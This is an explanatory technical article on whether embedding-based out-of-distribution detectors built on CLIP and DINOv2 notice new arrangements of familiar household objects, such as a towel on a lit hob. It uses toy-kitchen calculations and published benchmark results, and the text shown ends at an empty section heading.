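# Do embedding-based novelty detectors notice new combinations of familiar household objects?

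## How embedding-based detectors work and what counts as a new combination

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how poorly an input matches known data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers attach such detectors to image classifiers, cars, drones and robots because learned systems tend to behave unreliably on inputs unlike those they were trained on. An embedding-based detector compares vectors that a large pretrained network computes from each image. Many use vectors from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Most of the research concerns objects and scenes that are new to the system. A household robot can also encounter a problem that involves only objects it has seen many times, such as a towel on a lit hob, and it is much less clear that the same detectors react to that.

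A robot has a few hundred photographs of a kitchen on ordinary days, with a towel on the oven rail, a pan on the hob and a jug on the shelf. The scene could then change in several ways. Someone might leave a blowtorch, which appears in none of the photographs, on the worktop. The walls might be repainted, or the robot might move to a kitchen across the road. The towel might end up on the hob with the ring lit. Or everything might stay in its usual place, but the jug cracks or the hob stays on after everyone has gone to bed.

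| Change | Example | Usual name in the research | Compositional novelty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object | Blowtorch on the worktop | Semantic shift | No |
| New surroundings or look | New paint, evening light, another kitchen | Covariate shift | No |
| New arrangement | Towel on the lit hob | None settled | Yes |
| New state | Cracked jug, hob left on | None settled | Yes |

Compositional novelty is a new arrangement, pairing or state of familiar objects. Visual novelty is any unfamiliar appearance, regardless of what it means for the task. The two occur together in photographs, because a towel on a hob is a new combination that also looks unlike anything the camera has recorded in that spot. This is the main reason the evidence is hard to interpret.

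The standard terms for distribution shift don't fit a towel on a hob well. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes semantic shift, where new categories appear, from covariate shift, where the content stays the same and other features vary. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) concentrates on the same pair. A towel on a hob adds no new category, but it does change the content of the scene. Some researchers have named such cases. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) call inputs built from valid known parts "compositional OOD". Roboticists use the term "semantic anomaly", which Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) define in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* as an unusual combination of individually ordinary observations. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive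 Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) count "icy helipad" as a third concept alongside "ice" and "helipad".

Novel objects are not necessarily dangerous. In a drone test by Sinha and colleagues, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, although it was irrelevant to the landing.

### From a photograph to an alarm

An embedding is a vector of numbers that a trained network produces from an image or a text. In CLIP-B/16, a widely used version of CLIP, the vector has 512 entries. The vector's meaning lies in its direction relative to other vectors, which the network learns in training, so no single entry has to represent "towel".

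Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. They searched for pairs with 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query to prevent common subjects from dominating the data. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, that produce vectors in the same space. At each training step, the team computed the similarity between every image and every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, which gave more than a billion pairings. They then adjusted both networks to raise the similarity of the true pairings and lower that of the wrong ones. In an earlier attempt, they had trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow. Matching whole captions to images made training about four times as efficient as predicting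 the caption's words in no particular order.

This training task may cause a problem in the towel example. A network can usually pick the right caption out of 32,768 by identifying what the picture contains, since few of the other captions will mention the same objects in a different arrangement. CLIP may encode the arrangement anyway, but the training task does not obviously require it to.

The similarity is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of exactly 1 because length doesn't affect the result. The simplest detectors turn an entire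 photograph of the kitchen into one such vector, so moving a towel half a metre shows up in the score only if it changes the direction of the whole vector enough.

The threshold determines how far a scene must be from normal ones to raise the alarm. Sinha and colleagues set theirs using only normal scenes, and the same procedure applies to the kitchen. If the robot has 200 photographs of ordinary days, the detector scores each one by how poorly it matches the other 199, leaving out the photograph itself because it would match perfectly. It then sets the threshold so that 95% of the scores, or 190 of them, fall at or below it. Any new photograph that scores above the threshold raises the alarm.

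The procedure is attractive because nobody has to photograph accidents in advance. However, it controls only the rate of false alarms, and only as long as new images of the ordinary kitchen resemble the stored ones. It does not determine how many odd scenes will score above the threshold.

### Three designs

The detectors differ mainly in what they compare the image with.

A label-matching detector compares the image embedding with the text embeddings of a list of known class names. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version. The user supplies the names, CLIP embeds a sentence such as "this is a photo of a towel" for each, and the detector scores how clearly the image matches its best name compared with the others. The score threshold is typically set to accept 95% of known images. The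 comparison needs no photographs of the normal kitchen, and a new task requires only a new list of names.

The list of class names determines what such a detector is supposed to catch. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang et al., 2024) defines the target as images that belong to none of the class names the user provided. CLIP was trained on so much of the internet that "unknown" can no longer sensibly mean unknown to CLIP. The formal definition in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) likewise requires that the known and novel labels not overlap. By that standard, a towel on a lit hob is normal because "towel" and "hob" are both on the list, so a detector that doesn't flag it is working as specified. The same paper also surveys variants that add names for things that do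 not belong. To use one of these to detect unusual arrangements, someone would have to list "towel on a hob" and every other household mishap worth catching in advance.

A memory-based detector compares the embedding with stored embeddings of normal situations. Sinha and colleagues tested a CLIP version that measures the distance to the five closest stored scenes. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) describes a robot that compares its current view with stored observations and, when the match is too weak, asks a human expert for guidance before it acts. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) uses DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, to compute 256 embeddings per image, one for each small square patch, and looks for close matches among the stored patches. This locates the anomaly within the image, but it risks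 missing unusual arrangements, because a patch of towel can match a stored patch wherever the towel is. Ronecker and colleagues acknowledge that analysing embeddings in isolation may lose the context that atypical combinations depend on.

In this design, "new" means new to the robot, not necessarily new to CLIP. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP matches images with captions almost as well for novel combinations of known objects as for known combinations, provided that each object was common enough in its training data. An unusual pairing may therefore not produce an unusual embedding, so the detector has to find the novelty by comparing the embedding with the robot's own memory. If CLIP registers both objects, that comparison can help detect a pair that never appears together in memory. It helps less in a kitchen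 where the towel and hob are in the same frame every day, because that pairing is not new.

The remaining design describes the scene in words and then embeds the words. In the ship monitor from *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o writes one sentence about each camera image, and a text-embedding model turns the sentence into a vector for comparison with stored normal ones. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies a similar method to video. It stores separate descriptions for single objects and for pairs, and scores each new description by its closest match. An advantage of this design is that the descriptions mostly leave out evening light. But the detector can register an arrangement only if the description includes it. "A kitchen with a towel, a pan and a hob" fits both the safe scene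 and the dangerous one, whereas "a towel lying on a lit hob" fits only the dangerous one. The describing model's instructions matter just as much. The ship monitor's prompt instructs GPT-4o to report hazards relevant to navigation and to leave out the ship itself and the people on board, so a new arrangement on deck should not appear in the sentence.

### Counting alarms

Suppose a tester shows a detector 100 odd scenes and 100 normal ones, and it flags 80 of the odd and 10 of the normal. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, perhaps to 95% and 40%. Even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms in a home, where nearly every scene is normal. With a rate of 5%, a robot that checks one image a minute for sixteen hours a day would raise about 48 false alarms a day.

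Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing one. AUROC is the probability that a random odd scene gets a higher abnormality score than a random normal one. The 100 odd and 100 normal scenes make 10,000 pairs of one odd and one normal scene. If the odd scene scores higher in 9,000 of them, the AUROC is 90%. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 50%.

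Confusingly, Ming, Li, Liu and their respective colleagues count normal images as "positive", so their false positive rate is the share of novel images that the detector misses, usually at a threshold that passes 95% of normal images. Liu and colleagues had an image generator draw familiar objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a handle inside a cup. On these pictures, the label-matching detector of Ming and colleagues reached an AUROC of 54.5%, compared with 90.2% on the usual benchmark of unseen categories, textures and scenes. Its false positive rate was 95.5%, so it flagged 4.5% of the impossible objects while flagging 5% of the normal ones.

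The misplaced parts could be detected from these pictures. A detector that Liu and colleagues built on the same CLIP network, but which also checks where the parts sit relative to each other, reached 94.2%. Misplaced parts of one object differ from misplaced objects in a room, so the near-chance result suggests that an embedding-based detector might miss the towel but doesn't show that it would.

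### Why an alarm on an odd scene proves little

Suppose a detector raises the alarm in 90 of 100 trials in which someone puts a towel on a lit hob. If it also raises the alarm in 88 of 100 trials in which the towel is on its rail and someone has only opened the blinds, the 90 alarms are almost no evidence that it notices the combination of towel and hob.

Real detectors behave this way. The basic patch detector of Ronecker and colleagues flagged 36% of odd frames in a driving simulator and 49% of normal ones, so an alarm made it slightly more likely that a frame was normal. Unusual buildings and clumps of vegetation set the detector off, and the researchers concluded that it responded mainly to visual novelty. It could also flag an odd frame for the wrong reason. In one case, it flagged an unfamiliar model of truck but missed the traffic light that the truck was carrying.

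Sinha and colleagues compared the same CLIP detector with two different sets of images in memory. With normal images of the test routes, it flagged 86% of odd driving scenes and 5% of normal ones. With images only from routes that never passed an odd object, it flagged 99% and 57%. The detector caught more of the odd scenes, but the gap between the two rates shrank from 81 points to 42 because the slight visual differences of an unfamiliar road were now enough to trigger the detector.

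Even very small changes to an image can affect a detector. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's answer stayed the same, but the photograph's ranking under two detectors dropped by 38.4% and 39.6%. They also assembled 31,807 images of new kinds of object, drawn from the same collection as the familiar ones so that little besides the category would differ. Tests with these images showed that recent detectors were more sensitive to a changed appearance than to a new category. Those detectors ran on ordinary image classifiers rather than on CLIP, but the result with unfamiliar roads suggests that CLIP has the same weakness.

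This problem can be addressed with a matched control, a normal scene that differs from the familiar ones about as much as the odd scene does but lacks the new combination. For the towel on the lit hob, the tester would keep the room, camera and lighting fixed and photograph the same towel bunched up at the far end of its rail, with the ring lit under the usual pan. This changes roughly as many pixels but leaves every object where it belongs. If the detector flags the hob scene far more often than the control, it has responded to the arrangement of the objects, but if it flags both equally often, it has responded to the change in the towel's appearance.

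## Formal analysis: what each scoring rule can respond to

We can answer part of the question from the scoring formulas, without running an experiment, because a score can change only if something in its formula changes. Scores that compare an image with a list of names barely depend on how the objects are arranged. Scores that compare the image with stored scenes can detect a new arrangement, but only if it changes the embedding more than ordinary differences in light and viewpoint do.

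### A toy kitchen

The numbers in this kitchen are invented for illustration. It has a towel, a pan, a rail and a hob. Each contributes a vector of length 1 to the image embedding, and the four vectors are at right angles. The embedding also contains a binding vector of length b for each object in its place, one for "towel on rail" and one for "pan on hob". Finally, lighting and viewpoint add a nuisance vector of length n, which differs from photograph to photograph and is at right angles to everything else. An ordinary photograph then has the embedding

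z = towel + pan + rail + hob + (towel on rail) + (pan on hob) + nuisance

Because the parts are all at right angles to each other, the squared length of z is the sum of their squared lengths, 4 + 2b² + n². If b is 0.3 and n is 0.4, that is 4 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 4.34. Swapping the towel and the pan changes only the two binding vectors.

There is some support for treating an embedding as a sum of parts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied simple linear classifiers that learn from only some combinations of concepts. They proved that, for concepts with two possible values and under standard training, such classifiers can reliably recognise every other combination only if the embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, with changes in different concepts at right angles. Real models partly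 fit this description. In CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and the vision-only DINO family, such sums explained about 40–60% of the variation in the directions the classifiers used.

That result doesn't cover the binding vectors. Uselis and colleagues note that a list of concepts doesn't capture which attribute belongs to which object or how objects relate in space. The variation their sums left unexplained might include binding, or it might equally be something else.

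### Comparing an image with names

The standard label-matching score, which Ming and colleagues call maximum concept matching, is

S(z) = maxᵢ exp(cos(z, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, tⱼ)/τ)

Here tᵢ is the text embedding of the i-th known name, and the sum runs over all the names. The temperature τ controls how much the score magnifies differences between the names' cosines, and Ming and colleagues mostly set it to 1. The detector flags a photograph as novel when S falls below the threshold. Suppose the list has four names and τ is 1. If a photograph has a cosine of 0.3 with "towel" and 0.1 with the other three names, its score is about 0.29. If it has a cosine of 0.1 with all four, its score is 0.25, the lowest possible for a list of that length.

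In the toy kitchen, let the text embedding of each of the four objects' names be that object's vector. The cosine between the scene and each name is then 1/√4.34, or 0.48, both before and after the swap, so S is exactly 0.25 both times. S is the same for any b because none of the names has a component along the binding vectors, so even a version of CLIP that recorded arrangements perfectly would not help this detector. A real text embedding of "towel" may also partly encode bathrooms and rails, in which case moving the towel would shift the score a little, though not necessarily towards an alarm.

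Passing the swapped scene is also correct by the definition in Miyai and colleagues' survey, because every object in the scene is on the user's list.

This score can miss even an unknown object when the rest of the room is familiar. If an unknown object replaces the towel, the cosine with "towel" drops to 0, but "pan", "rail" and "hob" still fit as well as before. "Towel" now takes a smaller share of the total, which leaves more for the other three names. The score therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.28, and the scene is rated slightly more normal. A longer list makes this effect smaller but doesn't reverse it.

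Several teams have extended the score with words for things that do not belong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, compute the share of the total match that goes to known names:

S(z) = Σᵢ exp(cos(z, tᵢ)/τ) / [Σᵢ exp(cos(z, tᵢ)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(z, uⱼ)/τ)]

The uⱼ are the embeddings of the negative words, typically 10,000. An image of a blowtorch would match "blowtorch" or something close to it, which enlarges the denominator and lowers the score. The score adds up the matches to the known names so that an image can match two of them without penalty, as a husky might match both "husky" and "malamute". If a towel on a hob matches both "towel" and "hob", both matches count as evidence that the scene is normal.

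The negative words are unlikely to include any that describe arrangements, because a single noun rarely does. Jiang and colleagues take candidates from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a lexical database, and keep those whose embeddings lie furthest from the known names. An adjective such as "cracked" might describe a new state, so the method could in principle respond to the cracked jug if the word is selected and CLIP connects it with the image.

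A language model could propose whole phrases instead. In *NegAS* (2026), which applies negative labels to object detection, a language model generates candidate labels, and the method then keeps those least similar to the known names. This step would probably discard a phrase like "towel on a lit hob" because it contains two known names. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods' selection rules as heuristics that fail to capture how words relate in meaning, and corrects for the bias they introduce. This should give a better set of negative labels, but the set would still need to include descriptions of arrangements.

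Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, found that CLIP could not reliably match pictures of a dog and a cat with captions such as "a photo without the dog", so they trained a second text network on negated captions. One of their two decision rules first finds the best-fitting name and then compares two sentences about it, roughly "a photo of a towel" and "a photo without a towel". The detector flags the picture if the negated sentence fits better. A picture of a towel on the hob plainly contains a towel, so the first sentence should fit better and the detector should not flag it.

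Matching region by region makes the test easier to pass. An extra unknown object dilutes the embedding of the whole image, and the standard score may then reject a photograph that contains a known object. To prevent this, *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a second score, which applies the same formula to each of the image's 196 regions and takes the maximum over all names and regions. This score is high if even one region clearly matches one name. That suits someone who wants to find every photograph with a stretcher in it, whatever else is in the frame. In a kitchen, though, a clear view of the pan raises the score for the whole scene, even with the burning towel beside it.

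### Comparing an image with remembered scenes

The simplest memory-based score that Sinha and colleagues tested is the negative of the highest cosine similarity to any stored scene:

s(z) = −maxᵢ cos(z, zᵢ)

A high score now means the scene is abnormal. Other versions use the k closest scenes instead of only the closest. The threshold is again a quantile of the stored scenes' own scores, such as the 95th percentile.

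*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scales every embedding to length 1 and uses the Euclidean distance to the k-th closest stored embedding. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so distance and cosine rank the stored scenes identically. A cosine of 0.87 corresponds to a distance of about 0.52.

In the toy kitchen, any two photographs the detector compares have the same squared length, so their cosine is the squared length of the part they share divided by the squared length of either one. Two photographs of the ordinary arrangement share everything but the nuisance, which comes to 4 + 2 × 0.09 = 4.18. If the nuisance usually has length 0.4, we might set the threshold at the cosine of two such photographs when it reaches 0.8 in both, as on an unusually dark afternoon. That cosine is 4.18/(4.18 + 0.64), or about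 0.87, and the detector flags anything lower.

| New photograph | Shared part | Squared length | Cosine | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arrangement, usual nuisance | 4.18 | 4.34 | 0.96 | No |
| Ordinary arrangement, nuisance at the threshold | 4.18 | 4.82 | 0.87 | Borderline |
| Towel and pan swapped | 4.00 | 4.34 | 0.92 | No |
| Towel moved onto the hob, pan still there | 4.09 | 4.34 | 0.94 | No |
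| Unknown object in place of the towel | 3.09 | 4.34 | 0.71 | Yes |

The swap removes both binding vectors from the shared part, leaving the four object and place vectors, so the ratio is 4/4.34, or about 0.92. The unknown object removes the towel vector and its binding vector, leaving 3 + 0.09, so the ratio is 3.09/4.34, or about 0.71. The detector easily flags the unknown object but does not flag the swap. It also scores a normal kitchen on a dark afternoon as more novel than a kitchen where the towel and pan have switched places.

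How large would b have to be for the detector to catch the swap? The threshold also depends on b, because stronger binding makes ordinary scenes more alike. Writing x for 2b², the swapped scene falls exactly on the threshold when

4/(4.16 + x) = (4 + x)/(4.64 + x)

This simplifies to x² + 4.16x − 1.92 = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.42 and b ≈ 0.46. Below that, the detector misses every swap photographed under the usual conditions.

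Putting the towel on the hob while the pan stays where it is changes only one binding vector, so it is harder to detect. The same calculation with a shared part of 4 + b² gives a minimum b of about 0.65. Both results follow roughly from the rule that the squared length of the binding that changes, plus the usual squared nuisance, must exceed the squared nuisance at the threshold. For the swap, this requires 2b² + 0.16 > 0.64, or b above about 0.49. The exact figure is a little lower because stronger binding also tightens the threshold.

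Clutter has little effect if it stays put. Sixteen more familiar objects would push all the cosines, including the threshold, towards 1, and would raise the required b only from 0.46 to 0.48. Clutter does more harm if each added object also brings its own nuisance variation, as shiny jars would when their reflections changed with the sun.

The toy kitchen probably makes detection too easy in one respect, because it gives every object-place pairing its own direction at right angles to all the others. Thirty objects and twenty places make 600 pairings, but the CLIP-B/16 embedding has room for only 512 such directions, so at least some binding vectors would have to overlap. If "towel on rail" and "towel on hob" overlapped, moving the towel would change the embedding less than if they were at right angles.

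A memory-based detector can respond to a new arrangement of familiar objects, but whether it does depends on how large the binding signal is relative to ordinary variation. Neither size can be derived from the formulas, so both have to come from measurements of CLIP's embeddings and trials of finished detectors.

Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on the distance to the k-th neighbour makes the same decisions as an optimal classifier built from estimated probabilities. The distance works as an estimate of density, since a point whose neighbours are close lies where normal embeddings are common. For the proof, they assumed that abnormal inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense region. That may be fair when nothing is known about the abnormal inputs, but a rearranged kitchen consists almost entirely of normal parts, so its embedding is likely to fall right beside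 the normal ones or among them.

### Giving some directions more weight

Cosine similarity treats a change of 0.3 the same way in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures each change against how much the normal data vary in that direction:

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the normal embeddings and C is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction and which directions vary together. If the normal data fall into classes, the detector computes the distance to each class mean and takes the smallest.

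This could let the detector notice the towel on the hob. Suppose, for simplicity, that lighting moves the embedding along a single direction with a standard deviation of 0.4, while each binding direction has a standard deviation of only 0.05. A lighting change of 0.8 contributes (0.8/0.4)² = 4 to D². Moving the towel to the hob removes one binding vector of length 0.3 and adds another of the same length, and together these changes contribute 2 × (0.3/0.05)² = 72. The move now contributes 18 times as much as the lighting change, although b is still 0.3.

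C is difficult to estimate. Two hundred photographs can show variation in at most 199 directions, so in 512 dimensions the estimated matrix has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant to the variance in every direction. With a constant of 0.16, the lighting change contributes 2.0, while the moved towel contributes 1.1, or 1.6 with the usual lighting variation included. The detector would then rank the dark afternoon above the misplaced towel again. Without a constant that large, it would react strongly to anything that had never varied before, such as new curtains.

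Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the same two obstacles for detectors that use the features of ordinary image classifiers. The first is that the features may not separate normal from abnormal inputs. When they trained a network only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, it gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the normal images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. This corresponds to a toy kitchen in which b is zero, which no scoring rule can correct for.

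The features may instead contain the difference, but with so much irrelevant variation that it is hard to detect. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this on four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they used the abnormal images themselves to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that helped with one set of abnormal images made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

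The toy kitchen with b at 0.3 has this second problem. Someone who knew the direction of "towel on hob" could measure the embedding along it and find 0.3 where every normal photograph has 0. A detector that doesn't know which direction to check has to add that 0.3 to everything else that has changed. A probe that reads arrangements out of CLIP therefore shows that CLIP's embeddings contain that information, but not that a general detector would respond to it.

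### Comparing patch by patch

A patch detector gives each patch pⱼ of the new image its own score, based on the closest patch anywhere in the memory:

sⱼ = −max cos(pⱼ, p′), taken over every patch p′ of every stored image

Patches that score above the threshold form the anomaly map. Ronecker and colleagues' formula for a whole image also takes the maximum over the new patches. Read literally, it would classify an entire image as normal if a single patch of wall matched well, so their anomaly maps must use a separate score for each patch.

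The formula doesn't use a patch's position, so shuffling an image's grid of patch embeddings would leave every score unchanged. A patch of towel on the hob can therefore match a patch stored when the towel was somewhere else. Comparing each patch only with stored patches from the same part of the frame would make the scores depend on position. That could work for a fixed camera, but on a moving robot, everything in the frame shifts as the robot moves.

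There are two exceptions. First, a patch at the towel's edge may contain both cloth and glowing ring, a pattern that no stored patch has. Second, and more importantly, a patch embedding from a network like DINOv2 describes more than its own 14 × 14 pixels. The network mixes information between patches, so the embedding of a towel patch may carry some trace of the hob around it. Like the binding vector, this trace is detectable only if it exceeds the ordinary variation between towel patches.

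Ronecker and colleagues also tried averaging the patch embeddings within each object's outline, which produces one vector for the towel, one for the pan and so on. The detector still looks up each object separately, so it can detect a misplaced towel only through whatever context remains in the average.

Cohen, Tzachor and Hoshen (2023) give an industrial example of the problem in *Set Features for Anomaly Detection*. A normal bag contains two screws, two nuts and two washers. If a third nut replaces one of the washers, every part still has a good match in the memory, so a detector that judges parts one at a time does not flag the bag. They add that normal bags may differ from one another by more than a nut differs from a washer, which is the same nuisance problem as in the toy kitchen.

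Averaging all the patch embeddings into one vector can make different sets look the same. For example, {1, 3} and {2, 2} have the same average although they share no element. Cohen and colleagues project the patch embeddings onto many random directions, count how many fall into each interval along each direction, and compare these counts with those of normal images using the Mahalanobis distance. The counts distinguish {1, 3} from {2, 2}, and they change when a bag has one nut too many. By design, the method ignores the order of the patches, so swapping the towel and the pan leaves the counts unchanged unless the patch embeddings also carry context. The method could therefore detect a second towel in the kitchen more easily than one towel in the wrong place.

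### Larger and more varied memories

More photographs can make a memory-based detector more sensitive to arrangements. If the memory covers mornings, evenings and many camera positions, a new photograph is more likely to have a stored match taken under nearly the same conditions, which leaves less of the nuisance unmatched. Suppose this halves the unmatched nuisance in the toy kitchen, from 0.4 to 0.2 in the usual case and from 0.8 to 0.4 at the threshold. The threshold cosine rises to 4.18/4.34, or 0.96. With b still at 0.3, the swapped scene's cosine is only 4/4.22, or 0.95, so the detector now catches the swap. The smallest detectable b falls from 0.46 to 0.24.

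The variety of the photographs matters more than their number. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of their stored images, reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to match, and detected novel images about as well as with the full set. Sinha and colleagues ran their detectors on written descriptions of robot scenes and found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the share of normal concepts in memory, but only with the logarithm of the number of scenes. In one example, a detector could mistake an abnormal "swarming flock of birds" for the normal "flying bird" if the memory lacked other normal flying things, such as a blimp. With a small memory, scoring by the single closest scene or by Mahalanobis distance worked poorly for most of the language models they tried, while averaging over three to ten neighbours worked better.

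Near-duplicate frames make a detector too sensitive. If a robot stores one frame a second, every frame has an almost identical neighbour, so the stored scenes all score as extremely normal and the threshold becomes very strict. A change in light the next morning is then enough to cause a false alarm. To avoid this when setting their threshold, Ronecker and colleagues left out the whole recording that a frame came from, rather than just the frame.

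Adding varied photographs to the memory can also make a detector less sensitive. Suppose we add 20 photographs from one-off occasions, such as a birthday party or a visit from the decorators, to a memory of 200 ordinary ones, and none of the 20 resembles any other. The threshold must accept 95% of the 220, or 209 photographs. Only 200 are ordinary, so the threshold must loosen to accept nine of the odd ones, and this loosens it for every scene, including those with a towel on the hob.

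The new photographs may also contain the arrangement that the detector should catch. If the family sometimes dries a towel on the cold hob, the memory will hold both that scene and the usual one with a pan on the lit ring. A towel on the lit ring differs from the drying scene mainly in the ring's glow, and from the usual scene in the towel's position. With k set to 1, the detector will miss it if either difference is small enough.

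## Benchmark tests on unseen categories, textures and scenes

Most published tests of these detectors treat the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and measure how well the detector's score separates photographs of those classes from photographs of other things. CLIP-based detectors now do very well on the easier versions of these tests. But none of the standard test sets keeps the objects the same and changes only their arrangement, so a detector could get a perfect result and still miss a new combination such as a towel on a hob.

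### What each test set changes

The known images are usually ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, each with one label, such as "frying pan" or "bath towel". *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the four traditional sets of unknown images, which cover wildlife, scenes and textures. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) uses two harder sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, whose categories are easier to confuse with the known ones.

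| Unknown set | Contents | Images | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Animals, plants and fungi | About 10,000 | Species |
| SUN | Scenes | About 10,000 | Kind of place |
| Places | Scenes | About 10,000 | Kind of place |
| Textures | Surface patterns | About 5,600 | Texture |
| SSB-hard | 980 categories from the larger ImageNet collection | 49,000 | Closely related category |
| NINCO | Photographs that people checked one by one for ImageNet classes | 5,879 | Category |

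Benchmark builders filter out any image that belongs to a known category, as Li and colleagues describe. This makes sense for testing new categories, because a stray frying pan in the unknown set would count against a detector that correctly accepted it. But it also removes the images needed to test new combinations of household objects, in which every object belongs to a known category. Scene photographs may still contain some familiar objects, but the place, the viewpoint and most of the contents are also new, so an alarm can't be attributed to the arrangement.

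Researchers also divide the sets into "near" and "far" by how closely they resemble the known classes, but they disagree about where some sets belong. Li and colleagues count iNaturalist as near, while Dai and colleagues count it as far. A towel on a hob would be nearer than any of these sets because it contains no unknown category.

### Easy categories and near misses

Liu and colleagues compared more than a dozen detectors on the same CLIP-B/16 network. On the four traditional sets, Ming and colleagues' label-matching detector had an AUROC of 90.2% and missed 37.6% of unknown images at a threshold that passed 95% of known ones. Jiang and colleagues' negative labels improved these figures to 94.2% and 25.4%. Liu and colleagues' own detector, which uses a list of likely unknown things, reached 97.4% and missed 11.8%.

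Near misses are much harder to detect. On NINCO, label matching had an AUROC of 73.6% and missed 79.6% of the unknown images. Liu and colleagues' detector, again using its list, had an AUROC of 81.8% and missed 61.4%, compared with just over one in ten in the traditional sets.

Detection scores on bird photographs depend heavily on which images are treated as unknown. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, as the known data and the four traditional sets as the unknown data. Label matching with CLIP-B/16 had an average AUROC of 96.6%. Liu and colleagues used the same collection and network but treated about half of the species as known and the rest as unknown, and the AUROC was 75.4%. The test with held-out species is the better guide to detection in a kitchen, although each unknown species is still a new category rather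 than a new combination of familiar objects.

Some versions of the test are so easy that they leave almost no room for improvement. When Xu and colleagues used 101 kinds of food as the known data, label matching already averaged 99.3% against wildlife, scenes and textures, which look very different from food. Their own method prompts LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to suggest names for unknown things, then generates a picture of a suggestion and gives it to LLaVA to get a better one. This raised the average to 99.8%.

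Using a larger network also makes little difference. In Lee and colleagues' tests, moving from CLIP-B/16 to CLIP-L/14 raised the average AUROC on the traditional sets from 92.6% to 93.4%, but the score on Textures fell slightly.

### What drives success and what breaks it

Lee and colleagues also ran four standard scoring methods on ordinary image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The best method averaged 87.8%, compared with 92.6% for CLIP-B/16. They attribute CLIP's advantage to comparing images with class names. A known image usually matches the name of its own class well. The average similarity was about 0.51, compared with about 0.22 for the closest wrong name. An unknown image tends to lack such a match. Adding names for unrelated things widens the gap between known and unknown images, because unknown images match those names relatively well.

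Relying on names makes detection sensitive to the choice of words. When Lee and colleagues replaced class names with synonyms and paraphrased the sentences around them, the AUROC tended to fall further the more the embeddings of the new wording differed from those of the original (the correlation was about −0.42). In another experiment, the known classes were specific breeds, species or dishes, and the team added the broader category, such as "pet", as a name for unknown things. Detection became much worse on all four collections, presumably because every known image of a pet also matched "pet". Adding "a dangerous kitchen" to catch the towel might cause the same problem, since ordinary photographs of the kitchen would match that phrase too.

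CLIP-based detection was less affected by poor image quality. Blur and most kinds of pixel noise had little effect on the AUROC. However, Lee and colleagues corrupted both the known and unknown images, so their result shows that the detector could still separate the two groups, but a threshold set on sharp photographs might not work on blurred ones.

Liu and colleagues tested a change closer to what a household robot would encounter. They replaced the known ImageNet photographs with pictures from ObjectNet, which show the same 104 kinds of object from unusual angles, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. They kept the unknown images the same. The AUROC of label matching fell from 93.6% to 89.3%, and the share of unknown images it missed rose from 23.8% to 40.0%. With negative labels, the AUROC rose from 96.5% to 98.4%, so visual novelty doesn't affect all CLIP-based detectors equally.

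### Breaking an object into parts

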